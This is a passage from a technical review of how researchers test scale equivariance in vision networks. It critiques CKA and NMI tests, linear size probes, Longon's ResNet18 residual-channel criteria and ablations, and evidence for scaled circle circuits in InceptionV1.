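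Passing the test is necessary for equivariance but not sufficient. A rule that links Y and Y′ on the tested images may not extend to new ones, and the rules for different transformations may not combine as the transformations do. The test can also be too easy to pass. Schlesinger and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the pairs, matching each output with the transformed version of a different image. With coarse outputs, the Laplacian's true pairs shared 7.3 bits and the shuffled pairs shared 0.8. With the full 16-bit images and no filter, true and shuffled pairs both shared all 16 bits, because each image occurs only once and any pairing looks like a perfect rule. A layer's activations for photographs are almost always unique too, so nearly every layer would pass.

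#### Centred kernel alignment

For real networks, Schlesinger and colleagues therefore use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity between images. In its linear form, let K be a table of the dot products between the activations of every pair of images, after subtracting the average activation, and let K′ be the same table for the transformed images. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K' \rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K'\|}.$$

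Two photographs raise the score if their activations are similar both before and after the transformation. CKA equals 1 if $M_g$ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves all lengths and angles, as reordering the channels does. Multiplying all activations by the same factor does not change the score. A score below 1 therefore rules out equivariance with an orthogonal map, but a score of 1 does not prove equivariance. Raw pixels, with no network, score 1 for a quarter turn, and so does an invariant layer.

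The researchers again used shuffled pairs as a baseline. In one test on handwritten digits, shuffled pairs scored about 0.07 and true pairs above 0.99. Across several tasks, training on rotated data usually raised CKA in the last layer. For images, they measured the effect with 90-degree rotations, which only rearrange the pixels.

#### What breaks for scale

Rescaling breaks the assumptions behind both the NMI and linear CKA tests. If a layer passes on four black-or-white pixels unchanged and shrinking keeps every second pixel, the layer is exactly equivariant, because shrinking its output gives the same result as shrinking the image first. Its output contains 4 bits before shrinking and 2 bits after, and the two outputs share 2 bits, so NMI is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2) = 0.67. Linear CKA over all 16 images is 0.71, so both tests would wrongly reject the layer.

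NMI is simple to fix. Equivariance to shrinking requires Y to determine Y′ but not the reverse, so the right quantity is I(Y; Y′)/H(Y′), which equals 1 in this example. A test using this quantity would still be too easy to pass on photographs.

Rescaling affects CKA because real images have limited resolution and fixed borders. On an infinite plane with unlimited detail, enlarging two images by a factor of s would multiply their dot product by s², and CKA ignores a factor common to all pairs. Real rescaling removes fine detail or crops the edges, and it affects some images more than others. A network that uses a family of scaled copies also loses activity that shifts past the largest or smallest copy.

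CKA can also stay high when the features have been damaged. Schlesinger and colleagues kept only every second value of a feature grid in a rotation-equivariant network. For images turned by about 115 degrees, the direct equivariance error rose from 0.134 to 0.217, and blurring the grid first reduced it to 0.153. CKA was about 0.999 in all three cases. Fine detail contributes little to the overall similarity between images, so a high CKA after rescaling would not show that the detail had survived.

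A useful control, which has been applied to rotations, is to compute CKA directly between raw images and their transformed versions. For rescaling, this would show how much of a layer's score reflects the resemblance between an image and its enlargement.

### Reading object size with a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear model that predicts some quantity, such as object size, from a layer's activations. Andrearczyk, Graziani and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of Scale Equivariance in Internal Representations of CNNs*, trained one on InceptionV3, a later relative of InceptionV1. They used a deep layer called mixed8, with 1,280 channels, and averaged each channel over all positions. Instead of resizing images, which leaves artefacts that channels can respond to, they chose photographs in which the objects already differed in size. The probe predicted

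$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{area of the object's bounding box}}{\text{area of the image}}}$$

from a weighted sum of the 1,280 averages. They trained it on 220 photographs of albatrosses and tested it on other albatrosses, on kites (another bird) and on racing cars. A second version used the Lasso, a penalty that sets most weights to zero, and kept about 40 channels. The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average size.

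| Test images | All 1,280 channels | About 40 channels |
|---|---|---|
| Albatrosses | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Kites | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Racing cars | 0.09 | 0.56 |

The unrestricted probe had 1,280 weights but only 220 training photographs, so many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and the set it learned evidently relied on details specific to albatrosses. The smaller probe transferred better. A probe using only about 13 channels still reached an R² above 0.6 on albatrosses, although no single channel was enough. Andrearczyk and colleagues conclude that the network represents size in a few channels, and that it does so in a partly similar way for different objects.

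The probes' directions are only loosely similar. Two Lasso probes trained on albatrosses differed by 46 degrees, so even for one class the data do not determine a single direction. Albatross and car probes differed by 77 degrees, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions.

#### The area confound

Averaging a channel over all positions reveals object size even if every detector is scale invariant. Suppose a channel outputs 1 wherever there are feathers and 0 elsewhere, whatever the size of the bird. If the bird fills its bounding box, the channel's average is r². When r is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear fit that predicts r from r² has an R² of 0.94. A single invariant channel can therefore give a higher R² than any result in the table.

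Andrearczyk and colleagues recognise this problem and argue that area alone can't explain the transfer to new classes, because different neurons respond to birds and cars. But an area effect could transfer through the background. As the object grows, sky, water or road covers less of the picture, so the activation of a channel that responds to smooth surfaces would fall in all three classes. They considered reading the activations only at the object's centre, which would remove much of the confound, but found this hard because the centre can lie anywhere within the bounding box. Another possible control is to compare one large bird with a flock of small birds that covers the same area, since a probe that tracks area would predict the same size for both.

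#### Readable size is not equivariance

Andrearczyk and colleagues interpret a successful probe as showing linear equivariance, where rescaling the image moves the layer's activations along the probe's direction. The probe provides much weaker evidence, because it predicts only one number, while equivariance requires a map that predicts all of the layer's activations after rescaling.

A layer can encode an object's size without being equivariant to rescaling, or be equivariant without encoding size. If one channel gives the object's size and the other 1,279 change unpredictably when the image is rescaled, a probe can recover the object's size perfectly, but the layer is not equivariant. If a layer's activations are exactly the same for a dog at every size, the layer is equivariant with the identity as its map, but no probe can recover the dog's size from it.

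### What each measure would report

The table compares three idealised layers, ignoring image borders and interpolation. In the invariant layer, each channel keeps its response to a pattern as the image grows, but the response moves and spreads on the grid. In the layer of scaled copies, activity also moves to another channel. In the third layer, the activations for the original image are not enough to predict those for the rescaled image.

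| Measure | Invariant channels | Scaled copies | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing-rate score | High | Low outside each copy's own range | Low |
| Fitted map | Small error; each channel predicts itself | Small error; channels predict one another | Large error |
| Lie derivative, channels kept separate | Near zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Channel matching | High; best match is the same channel | High; best match is another channel | Near the chance level |
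| SEIS | High $S_{\text{equiv}}$, lower $S_{\text{inv}}$ | Low, as if information were lost | Low |
| NMI | 1 if rescaling is reversible | 1 if rescaling is reversible | Below 1, unless every output is unique |
| CKA | Near 1 | Near 1 if the map preserves lengths and angles | Usually lower, but can stay high |
| Linear probe on averaged channels | High, through area | High | Can be high or low |

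Only fitted maps and channel matching distinguish all three layers, and only under favourable conditions. A fitted linear map can have a large error because the true map is nonlinear, and channel matching fails if the copies are in another layer.

These measures do not use the weights, so they cannot identify the mechanism that produces the activations. For example, every score in the table would be the same whether ring detectors A and B had matching or unrelated weights, as long as the activations were the same on every test image. CKA also does not show whether individual channels are copies. Its score would stay the same if we replaced the channels with orthogonal mixtures of themselves, even though there might no longer be any channel that is a scaled copy of another.

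If a fitted map predicts B after an enlargement almost entirely from A before the enlargement, the weights of A and B are at least worth comparing.

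## Single channels in ResNet18: responses at two scales and the effect of removing them

Researchers can test whether a single channel tolerates changes of size by showing the network one pattern at many sizes and plotting the channel's response against size. Neuroscientists have long recorded such size-tuning curves from the inferotemporal cortex (IT), a region of the monkey brain involved in recognising objects. Tripp (2016) made the same measurements in the last three layers of AlexNet and of VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, in *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex*.

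Bandwidth, a common summary of a size-tuning curve, is the number of doublings between the smallest and largest sizes at which the response is at least half its peak. Ring detector A from the first section has a bandwidth of 1.3 doublings, and the sum A + B has one of 2.0. If adding two channels builds tolerance to size, the sum should have a wider bandwidth than either channel alone.

Tripp showed pictures of a banana, a shoe and a car on grey backgrounds and measured bandwidths for the 200 units that responded most strongly to each object. The bandwidths in AlexNet were most often around 1 doubling, with a maximum of 4.6. In monkey IT they were most often around 1.5, and a few reached 4 or more.

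Bandwidth describes tolerance for one object. A unit may also keep the same preferences among objects at every size, even if its responses get weaker. Tripp tested this with six shapes at three sizes. In AlexNet's second-to-last layer, many units had similar preferences at all three sizes, with average correlations above 0.75, but only a small minority preferred the same size for all six shapes. A unit's preferred size therefore usually depends on the shape, so testing a channel with only one pattern cannot establish its tolerance in general.

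Rodríguez, Yu and colleagues, in *Beyond neural predictivity*, tested ResNet18 with curved outlines at four sizes, from 40% to 100% of full size. They fitted a straight line to each unit's response against size and took the median absolute slope across each layer. A lower score means responses change less with size. Even ResNet18's best layer scored 0.754. A network that explicitly pools over neighbouring sizes scored 0.080, but its training also included a penalty for responding differently at neighbouring sizes.

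A straight-line fit can miss strong size tuning. A unit with responses of 0.2, 1, 1 and 0.2 at the four sizes has a slope of zero, although its response varies fivefold. The median also depends little on a minority of units, so it could be high even if a fifth of a layer's channels were perfectly invariant. ResNet18's poor score is therefore compatible with Longon's finding that up to 18% of the channels in some blocks appear scale invariant.

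### Longon's hypothesis and criteria

Longon's ResNet18 study is a five-page workshop paper from CVPR 2025, a computer vision conference. It tests the hypothesis, introduced in the first section, that in some channels a block's input (In) responds to a small version of a pattern and its computed output (Pre) responds to a larger one, so their sum (Post) responds to both.

Longon assumes that In contains the small version because its neurons usually have smaller receptive fields than those in Pre. In block 2.1 (the second block of the second stage, since blocks are numbered from 0 within each stage), the fields are at most 67 pixels wide for In and 99 for Pre. In block 3.1, they are at most 147 and 211 pixels wide, respectively. A wider field lets a neuron detect a larger pattern, but not necessarily a larger version of the same pattern.

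The test patterns come from feature visualisation. For each channel, Longon generated one image, $\hat{x}_{\text{In}}$, that strongly activates the central neuron of In, and another, $\hat{x}_{\text{Pre}}$, that does the same for Pre. The function S is the enlargement by s = 2 described earlier, in which the central 112 × 112 pixels fill the whole 224 × 224 frame. A channel passes if it meets both of these criteria:

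$$\text{Pre}_c\big(S(\hat{x}_{\text{In}})\big) > \text{ReLU}\big(\text{Pre}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{In}})\big), \qquad \frac{2}{3} < \frac{\text{Post}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{In}})}{\text{Post}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{Pre}})} < \frac{3}{2}.$$

The first criterion requires Pre to respond more strongly to In's preferred image after enlargement than before. The ReLU excludes channels whose response only becomes less negative. The second criterion requires Post to respond about equally to In's and Pre's preferred images.

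The ring detectors pass both criteria if A is in In and B is in Pre. Enlarging the 4-pixel ring raises B's response from 0.2 to 1, and A's and B's responses add up to 1.2 for each detector's preferred ring.

### How many channels pass

Longon tested seven of ResNet18's eight blocks. The first block's input comes from a pooling step, which makes feature visualisation difficult. An earlier preprint by Longon, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, used the same two criteria and added a third for shrinking:

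$$\text{In}_c\big(S^{-1}(\hat{x}_{\text{Pre}})\big) > \text{ReLU}\big(\text{In}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{Pre}})\big),$$

where $S^{-1}$ shrinks the image to 112 × 112 pixels and fills the margins with its reflection. The preprint also repeated the test using the nine ImageNet validation photographs that most activate each central neuron. The last column of the table gives the number of channels that passed all three criteria with both kinds of image.

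| Block | Channels | Passed two criteria (2025) | Share | Passed three criteria, synthetic images and photographs (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 1 |
| 2.0 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% | 4 |
| 2.1 | 128 | 23 | 18.0% | 9 |
| 3.0 | 256 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 3.1 | 256 | 46 | 18.0% | 9 |
| 4.0 | 512 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4.1 | 512 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The results for block 2.0 are inconsistent. At least four channels passed all three criteria in 2024, but only two passed the first two criteria in 2025. At least two channels must therefore have changed from pass to fail. Longon warns that results may vary because feature visualisation involves randomness, but does not measure how much. Repeating the process with, say, 20 sets of images would show which channels pass reliably.

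The passing channels in block 3.1 include detectors for oriented cylinders, a spotted texture and a complex curve. Each preferred pattern appears smaller in In than in Pre. Longon also observes that the nine photographs that most activate In never overlap with the nine for Pre, while those for Post are often a mixture of the two. This fits the hypothesis, but it would also happen if In and Pre detected unrelated patterns.

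The second criterion partly explains why some blocks have no passing channels. The preprint found that in the blocks that halve the resolution (2.0, 3.0 and 4.0), most channels respond much more strongly to the pattern preferred by the computed output than to the one preferred by the input, as does every channel in block 4.1. Without the second criterion, an appreciable share of the channels in block 3.0 passed, but only a few in 4.0 and 4.1 did.

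The test is also less suitable for the deepest blocks. The preferred pattern of In can be up to 211 pixels wide in block 4.0, so cropping to 112 pixels may remove most of it. The absence of passing channels is therefore weak evidence that these blocks contain no scaled copies.

### Passing without being scale invariant

Neither criterion compares Post's responses to the same pattern at two sizes. The second criterion compares its responses to two different images, so a channel that adds unrelated features can pass if their peak responses are similar. Only the first criterion tests whether the two features are related, and any increase satisfies it. The preprint found that Pre often responds negatively to In's preferred image. In those channels, any positive response to the enlarged image meets the first criterion.

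For example, suppose In detects a pattern of small dots and Pre detects broad stripes. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Image | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots (preferred by In) | 8.0 | −0.5 | 7.5 |
| Dots enlarged by 2 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Stripes (preferred by Pre) | 0.5 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Stripes shrunk by half | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The channel passes the first criterion because 0.3 is greater than 0, the second because 7.5/8.0 = 0.94, and the third criterion from the preprint because 0.7 is greater than 0.5. Yet it detects two unrelated patterns, each at roughly one size, since Post's response falls by 83% when the dots double in size and by 88% when the stripes shrink by half.

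The preprint includes a measure that would expose this channel. Its scale metric adds the two increases after dividing each by the corresponding peak response:

$$SM_c = \frac{\text{Pre}_c(S(\hat{x}_{\text{In}})) - \text{ReLU}(\text{Pre}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{In}}))}{\text{Pre}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{Pre}})} + \frac{\text{In}_c(S^{-1}(\hat{x}_{\text{Pre}})) - \text{ReLU}(\text{In}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{Pre}}))}{\text{In}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{In}})}.$$

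The invented channel scores 0.04 + 0.025 = 0.065, and the ring detectors score 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. But Longon used the metric only to rank channels that had already passed and set no minimum score, and the 2025 paper leaves the metric out. The preprint acknowledges that the criteria are insufficient and probably produce false positives.

A more direct test would compare $\text{Post}_c(S(\hat{x}_{\text{In}}))$ with $\text{Post}_c(\hat{x}_{\text{In}})$. Their ratio is 1 for the ring detectors and 0.17 for the invented channel.

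#### How many would pass by chance?

It is hard to judge whether 18% is a high share without a chance baseline. Suppose Pre's responses to In's preferred image before and after enlargement were independent random numbers from the same distribution, equally likely to be positive or negative. The second response would be positive half the time, and in three quarters of those cases it would also exceed the first. So 3/8 of all channels, or 96 of the 256 in block 3.1, would meet the first criterion. If half of those also met the second, 48 channels would pass by chance, compared with the 46 that Longon found.

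This does not show that Longon's result is due to chance, because the real responses are not independent and the share of channels that meet the second criterion may be well below half. A better baseline would use mismatched images. For each Pre channel in block 3.1, one could enlarge the preferred images of the other 255 In channels and measure the increase in response. If the Pre channel contains a larger version of the pattern in its own In channel, the image from that In channel should produce one of the largest increases.

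#### Enlargement also fills the receptive field

Pre's response may also rise simply because the enlarged pattern fills more of its receptive field. In block 2.1, the image made for a neuron in In contains an optimised pattern about 67 pixels wide, because pixels outside that neuron's receptive field don't affect it. This pattern covers less than half the area of Pre's 99-pixel receptive field. After enlargement, it is about 134 pixels wide and covers the whole field. A Pre neuron that responds to almost any texture might therefore respond more strongly to the enlarged image.

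A control could fill the larger field with copies of the pattern at its original size. If the copies raise Pre's response as much as enlarging the pattern does, the increase is not evidence of a larger version of the pattern.

#### One scale factor and synthetic images

Longon tested only s = 2, although the receptive fields of In and Pre differ in width by a factor of about 1.5 in block 2.1 and 1.4 in block 3.1. A channel might fail the test if its large version is 1.5 times the size of its small version, and one that passes might still respond weakly to sizes between the two. A full size-tuning curve for In, Pre and Post would address both problems and show whether the sum has a wider bandwidth than In or Pre alone.

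The 2025 criteria also depend entirely on synthetic images. The 2024 check with photographs partly addresses this, but even a tiny increase passes. Longon also used different amounts of random shifting to make the images for different layers, from none in the early blocks to the usual amount in the later ones. Differences between the images for In and Pre may therefore partly reflect how Longon made them.

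The criteria can also miss scale-invariant channels. If In is already invariant and the block passes it on almost unchanged, Post responds much more strongly to In's preferred image than to Pre's, so the channel fails the second criterion. The counts are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of scale-invariant channels in ResNet18.

### Removing the passing channels

Longon next tested whether the passing channels help ResNet18 recognise enlarged objects, using blocks 2.1 and 3.1, which have the largest shares of these channels. In each block, Longon ablated the Post activations of all the passing channels (23 in block 2.1 and 46 in block 3.1) by the averaging method described earlier. For comparison, Longon also ablated ten random sets of channels that had failed the criteria, each set containing as many channels as had passed in that block.

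Each test used the ImageNet validation photographs unenlarged and at five levels of enlargement. Longon cropped the centre of a 256-pixel image and resized the crop to 224 pixels. The percentage given for each level is the reduction in the crop's width.

| Reduction | Width of crop (pixels) | Area kept | Enlargement relative to the full 256-pixel image | Enlargement relative to the standard 224-pixel crop |
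|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 231 | 81% | 1.11 | 0.97 |
| 20% | 205 | 64% | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| 30% | 180 | 49% | 1.42 | 1.24 |
| 40% | 154 | 36% | 1.66 | 1.45 |
| 50% | 128 | 25% | 2.00 | 1.75 |

The paper does not specify how the unscaled photographs were cropped. If Longon used the standard 224-pixel crop, the 10% condition makes objects slightly smaller instead of larger.

At each degree of enlargement, Longon calculated the average ratio

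$$R = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\text{accuracy without the passing channels}}{\text{accuracy without random set } i}.$$

A ratio below 1 means that removing the passing channels does more damage than removing a random set. The passing channels might be more useful in general, not just for handling changes of size, so Longon compared the ratio for enlarged photographs with the ratio for unscaled ones. In an invented example, accuracy on unscaled photographs is 60% without the passing channels and 59% without a random set, so the ratio is 1.017. If the accuracies on enlarged photographs are 40% and 41%, the ratio falls to 0.976. This drop would mean that the passing channels matter more, relative to the random ones, when the photographs are enlarged.

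Longon also screened the random sets by how much their removal lowered accuracy on unscaled photographs. In block 2.1, Longon used only sets whose removal lowered accuracy more than removing the passing channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so Longon also accepted sets whose removal left accuracy up to 1% higher than removing the passing channels did. The matching is therefore weaker in block 3.1, and the passing channels there seem to be unusually important even on unscaled photographs.

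In both blocks, the ratio was lower at all five degrees of enlargement than for unscaled photographs. Longon describes the effects as small but consistent across degrees of enlargement and random sets, and takes them as evidence that the passing channels support recognition at different sizes.

#### Why the ratio could fall anyway

The screening itself could produce this result through regression to the mean. Longon selected random sets that do a lot of damage on unscaled photographs, which may have favoured sets whose damage is partly specific to those photographs. On enlarged photographs, such sets would tend to do less damage relative to the passing channels, so the ratio would fall even if the passing channels had no special role.

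For example, suppose that removing either the passing channels or a typical random set leaves 60% accuracy on unscaled photographs and 40% on enlarged ones. The screen selects random sets whose removal leaves only 59% on unscaled photographs. If half of that extra damage is specific to unscaled photographs, removing these sets leaves about 39.7% on enlarged ones. The ratio then falls from 1.017 on unscaled photographs to 1.008 on enlarged ones, although the passing channels are no more useful for enlarged objects than any others.

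The size of this bias in Longon's experiment is unknown. One could measure it by treating a random set of channels as the passing channels, screening comparison sets in the same way and calculating how far the ratio falls. Repeating this many times would show how often a drop as large as Longon's occurs by chance.

The ratio can also fall because accuracy drops overall. If accuracy on unscaled photographs is 60% after removing random channels and 59.5% after removing the passing ones, the ratio is 59.5/60 = 0.992. With the same half-point gap at around 40% accuracy, the ratio is 39.5/40 = 0.988. This could affect block 3.1, where the weaker matching allows the unscaled ratio to be below 1.

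The consistency of the results is weaker evidence than it appears, because Longon used the same random sets at every degree of enlargement, so the five results are not independent. Each block also has only one set of passing channels, and the error bars show only the variation between random sets, not how the result might change if a new round of feature visualisation selected different channels.

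#### What the ablation supports

Longon changed only the selected channels, so any loss of accuracy was caused by removing them. The results also suggest that the passing channels matter slightly more for cropped and enlarged photographs than for unscaled ones, though screening may have biased this result.

These results do not show that size is the reason. Because this procedure also removes context and blurs the image, the passing channels might be more useful for blurred images, or for recognising an object from its central part. The controls for context and lost detail described earlier could separate these effects. Shrinking the photographs would also be a useful test, since the hypothesis is about tolerance to both smaller and larger patterns.

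The ablation also does not test the proposed mechanism, because replacing Post removes the contributions of both In and Pre. A more specific experiment would replace only one of them before the addition. If the hypothesis is correct, removing In's contribution should mainly weaken responses to small patterns, and removing Pre's should mainly weaken responses to large ones. In the invented channel that detects dots and stripes, removing In's contribution would eliminate the response to dots, and enlarging the dots would not restore a strong response.

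### Networks with and without a residual stream

Longon acknowledges that the criteria rely on synthetic images and suggests that future work test a wider range of photographs and examine the weights. Longon also notes that the ablation effect is small, so tolerance to size may depend on other mechanisms as well. Longon proposes training two otherwise equivalent networks from scratch, one with residual connections and one without, and comparing their accuracy on rescaled images to measure how much the residual connections contribute.

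More specifically, the preprint predicts that a network without residual connections would have more scaled copies of patterns within single layers than ResNet18 does. Each layer in such a network receives input only from the layer before it, so the network would need a small and a large version of a pattern in the same layer to combine them. Finding more of these copies would suggest that the network compensates for the missing connections.

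Comparing only the accuracy of the two networks would be harder to interpret, because residual connections also make networks easier to train, and the network without them might be less accurate at every size. Researchers would need to match the networks' accuracy at the original size and repeat the training from several random starting points. Equal tolerance to size would not refute Longon's hypothesis, because the network without residual connections could have learned another way to tolerate changes in size. Perzanowski and Lindeberg note that their purpose-built type of network is provably scale equivariant with or without residual connections, so scaled copies do not require them.

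Longon also suggests studying CORNet-S, a recurrent network that applies the same weights repeatedly. This could allow it to detect the same feature at several sizes, and a bypass connection could then add the results. Some connections in the visual systems of monkeys and mice also bypass intermediate areas. If these connections work as Longon proposes for ResNet18, scale-invariant neurons deep in the visual system should respond sooner to small versions of a pattern than to large ones, because the signal for the small version skips some processing.

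No replication of the ResNet18 study appears to exist as of December 2026.

### Searching for the changes a unit tolerates

Longon chose enlargement by a factor of 2 in advance, so the criteria cannot reveal other changes that a channel tolerates. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, introduces Stretch-and-Squeeze, a method that searches for such changes without specifying them beforehand.

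The search begins with a reference image x* that strongly activates the chosen unit u. It looks for a new image x that differs as much as possible from x* but produces nearly the same response:

$$\text{maximise } \|a(x) - a(x^*)\| \quad \text{and} \quad \text{minimise } |u(x) - u(x^*)|.$$

Here a can be the pixels themselves or the activations of any layer before the unit. The search works as follows:

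1. A neural network trained to generate images turns lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures. The first lists are random.
2. The program measures how far each picture is from the reference and how much the unit's response differs.
3. It ranks the 50 candidates. One picture beats another if it is better on one objective and at least as good on the other.
4. An evolutionary algorithm uses the best 30% to produce the next 50, for up to 500 rounds.

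The method requires only the network's activations, not its weights or gradients, so it could also work with recordings from a brain.

Tausani and colleagues mainly studied ResNet50's output units, each corresponding to one ImageNet class. They used 77 of these units in a version of the network trained to resist adversarial examples. When the search maximised the difference in pixels, the new images reduced the unit's response by an average of 34%. They also rotated, shifted and rescaled the reference images. Even the most extreme of these standard transformations changed the pixels less than the search did but weakened the response substantially more. Tausani and colleagues conclude that the changes that weaken a unit's response least are not necessarily the ones researchers usually test.

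The kind of change depended on where the search measured the difference. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, and sometimes size. Maximising it in a middle layer mainly changed texture and colour. Maximising it in a deep layer tended to change the viewpoint or add copies of the object.

The choice of distance partly explains the first result. The average distance between the new images and their references was 271, out of a possible 388. This corresponds to a typical change of 0.70 in pixel values that run from 0 to 1, so much of the image must switch between light and dark. Changing an object's size while keeping its colours and background usually alters the pixels much less. The unit may therefore tolerate changes of size even if the search does not find them.

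Tausani and colleagues also applied the method to 50 units in each of two hidden layers of ResNet50. They counted a run as successful when at least 90% of its current images activated the unit as strongly as the photograph in the ImageNet training set that activated it most.

| Network | Successful runs, earlier layer | Successful runs, later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 67% | 27% |
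| ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples | 88% | 89% |

Even the unsuccessful runs often produced high activations. Tausani and colleagues compared several images for the same unit and could see which part of the reference image mattered and how it could vary. They judged this by eye and did not measure tolerance to size separately. They also tested ResNet18, but only its output units.

The method could help identify false positives among the channels that passed Longon's criteria. For the invented channel, a search starting from the dots might arrive at the stripes, which would show that the channel responds to two different patterns. For a channel that fits Longon's hypothesis, the search might arrive at a larger version of the original pattern. But it might instead find a different change that alters the image more, so a size-tuning curve would still be needed to measure the channel's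 tolerance to size.

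## Evidence from the weights of InceptionV1 and other networks

Two channels can respond to the same pattern at different sizes and still have unrelated connections, so a claim about scaled circuitry needs evidence from the weights. Researchers have studied the weights of InceptionV1 most closely, largely in the Circuits thread, a series of articles that the online journal *Distill* began publishing in 2020. The articles call the network's first three convolutional layers conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2, and the later Inception modules mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on.

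### How to read a circuit

Between the 192 channels of conv2d2 and the 256 of mixed3a there are 49,152 grids of weights, one for each pair of channels, which is far too many to inspect one by one. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, explain how to choose and interpret a few of them. In outline, the procedure is:

1. Choose an output channel, such as a suspected car detector.
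2. Find the input channels with the largest weights to it, positive or negative.
3. Label each channel with its feature visualisation, which serves as a readable name in place of a number.
4. Plot the grid for each chosen pair. A positive weight at the top of the grid means that the input pattern raises the output when it appears above the centre.
5. Repeat this for related output channels and check whether the same grids recur, perhaps rotated or mirrored.

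For one car detector in InceptionV1, the plots show that it responds to windows above wheels.

The second step leaves out a long tail of small weights, and Voss and colleagues do not know how much of the computation depends on them. The third step can mislead when a channel represents several things.

### Expanded weights

Often the interesting connection is between layers that are not adjacent. Many InceptionV1 filters, for example, sit behind a bottleneck, a 1 × 1 convolution that reduces the number of channels to save computation. Bottleneck channels tend to represent several things at once, so it is easier to skip them and relate the output to the wider layer before. If A and B are the weights of two successive layers, the approximation is

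$$y = B\,\text{ReLU}(Ax) \approx BAx,$$

and the product BA gives the expanded weights. In practice, Voss and colleagues calculate them by differentiating the output with respect to the earlier layer, after removing each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one.

Expanded weights could reveal some scaled copies that are not visible in the weights of a single layer. As the section on mathematics showed, two 3 × 3 layers can together implement a kernel spread over 5 × 5 positions that neither layer's weights resemble. Multiplying the two layers' weights recovers the whole kernel.

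The approximation fails when the ReLUs are essential to the computation. Let L and R be the amounts of fine texture to the left and right of a point. Suppose one detector computes ReLU(L − R), another computes ReLU(R − L), and a boundary detector adds them. Its output is |L − R|, so it responds to a change of texture in either direction. Without the ReLUs, the sum is (L − R) + (R − L) = 0, so texture appears to have no effect in the expanded weights. Voss and colleagues found this cancellation in a real boundary detector, channel 345 of mixed3b. Two circuits could therefore have matching expanded weights and still work differently.

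### Circles and evolutes at several sizes

The main evidence for scaled circuitry in InceptionV1 comes from Olah and colleagues, in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. They examine how the network builds circle detectors of different sizes from curve detectors. They also examine evolute detectors, which respond to curves that face away from a central point. In idealised form, the positive weights lie in these positions:

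| Curve that the input channel detects | Position in a circle detector's grid | Position in an evolute detector's grid |
|---|---|---|
| ∩ | top | bottom |
| ∪ | bottom | top |
| ( | left | right |
| ) | right | left |

Olah and colleagues plot the weights for three steps through the network. The receptive fields in the next table follow from the formula in the first section. The grid spacing is the distance, in image pixels, between neighbouring positions on the grid where the kernel operates.

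| Connection | Detectors built from curves | Widest receptive field of the inputs (pixels) | Grid spacing (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 to mixed3a | Small circle | 19 | 8 |
| mixed3a to mixed3b | Medium evolute | 59 | 8 |
| mixed3b to mixed4a | Large circle and large evolute | 91 | 16 |

The plots show the same general arrangement for the small and large circles, and likewise for the medium and large evolutes. Each pattern therefore appears at only two sizes.

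Geometry and stride both help explain the repetition. The top of a circle is a ∩ whatever the circle's size, so any detector that assembles circles from curves needs roughly the same arrangement. Stride makes later grids coarser, so the same arrangement can cover a larger circle without the weights being spread out. A weight two cells from the centre of a kernel is 16 pixels away in mixed3a but 32 in mixed4a. In both comparisons, the later grid is twice as coarse, so under the scaled-weight rule the kernels should be identical at s = 2.

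The rule also requires the input curves to be scaled copies of each other, but this is only roughly true. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found curve detectors in four successive layers that differ in more than size. Some in conv2d2 respond most strongly to several concentric curves, and others to an edge with short lines sticking out of it. Curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also have "echoes", weak responses to curves facing the opposite way, while those in mixed3b do not. A small circle detector whose ∩ inputs respond weakly to ∪ would itself respond weakly to evolutes, unless other weights cancel the effect. The large circle detector does not have this problem, so the two may need different weights.

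The mixed3b curve detectors also respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and even somewhat to straight edges. A detector that responded equally to curves of any radius would be its own scaled copy, so the rule could still hold. But then the grid spacing, rather than a preference for larger curves, would determine the circle's size.

Olah and colleagues also show a small circle detector built from short edges instead of curves. The edges lie along the circle, so the arrangement is similar, but the inputs are different features. This InceptionV1 detector is a counterexample to Longon's claim that scaled features must have correspondingly scaled circuitry, at least if "circuitry" means the connections from one layer to the next.

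### How strong is the match?

Almost any working circuit that detects circles mainly from curve detectors will place the curves around a ring, so a ring in the weights of both channels is weak evidence that they closely match. The plots are still informative, because a network could have built the large circle detector in another way, for instance by combining the outputs of smaller circle detectors. Stronger evidence would be agreement in details that the geometry of a circle doesn't determine, such as the relative strengths of the weights and the positions of the negative ones.

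Olah and colleagues judge the match by eye. They do not report a similarity score or compare unrelated pairs of circuits, so readers cannot tell how often kernels would look this similar by chance. This is a concern because Voss and colleagues find that expanded weights across several layers are typically smooth, and smooth patterns on a small grid can differ in only a few ways.

The circle and evolute circuits are hand-picked illustrations, which adds to the uncertainty. Olah and colleagues do not report how many other circles or evolutes fit the pattern. For two other circuits in the article, one linking colour detectors and one linking curve detectors, they say that they chose units with simple connections. They also acknowledge that families can have missing members and that one copy "may be wired up slightly differently". Their evidence supports the claim that InceptionV1 contains some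 roughly scaled circuits, but it is not enough to estimate how common or how exact they are.

### Rotated copies in a single layer

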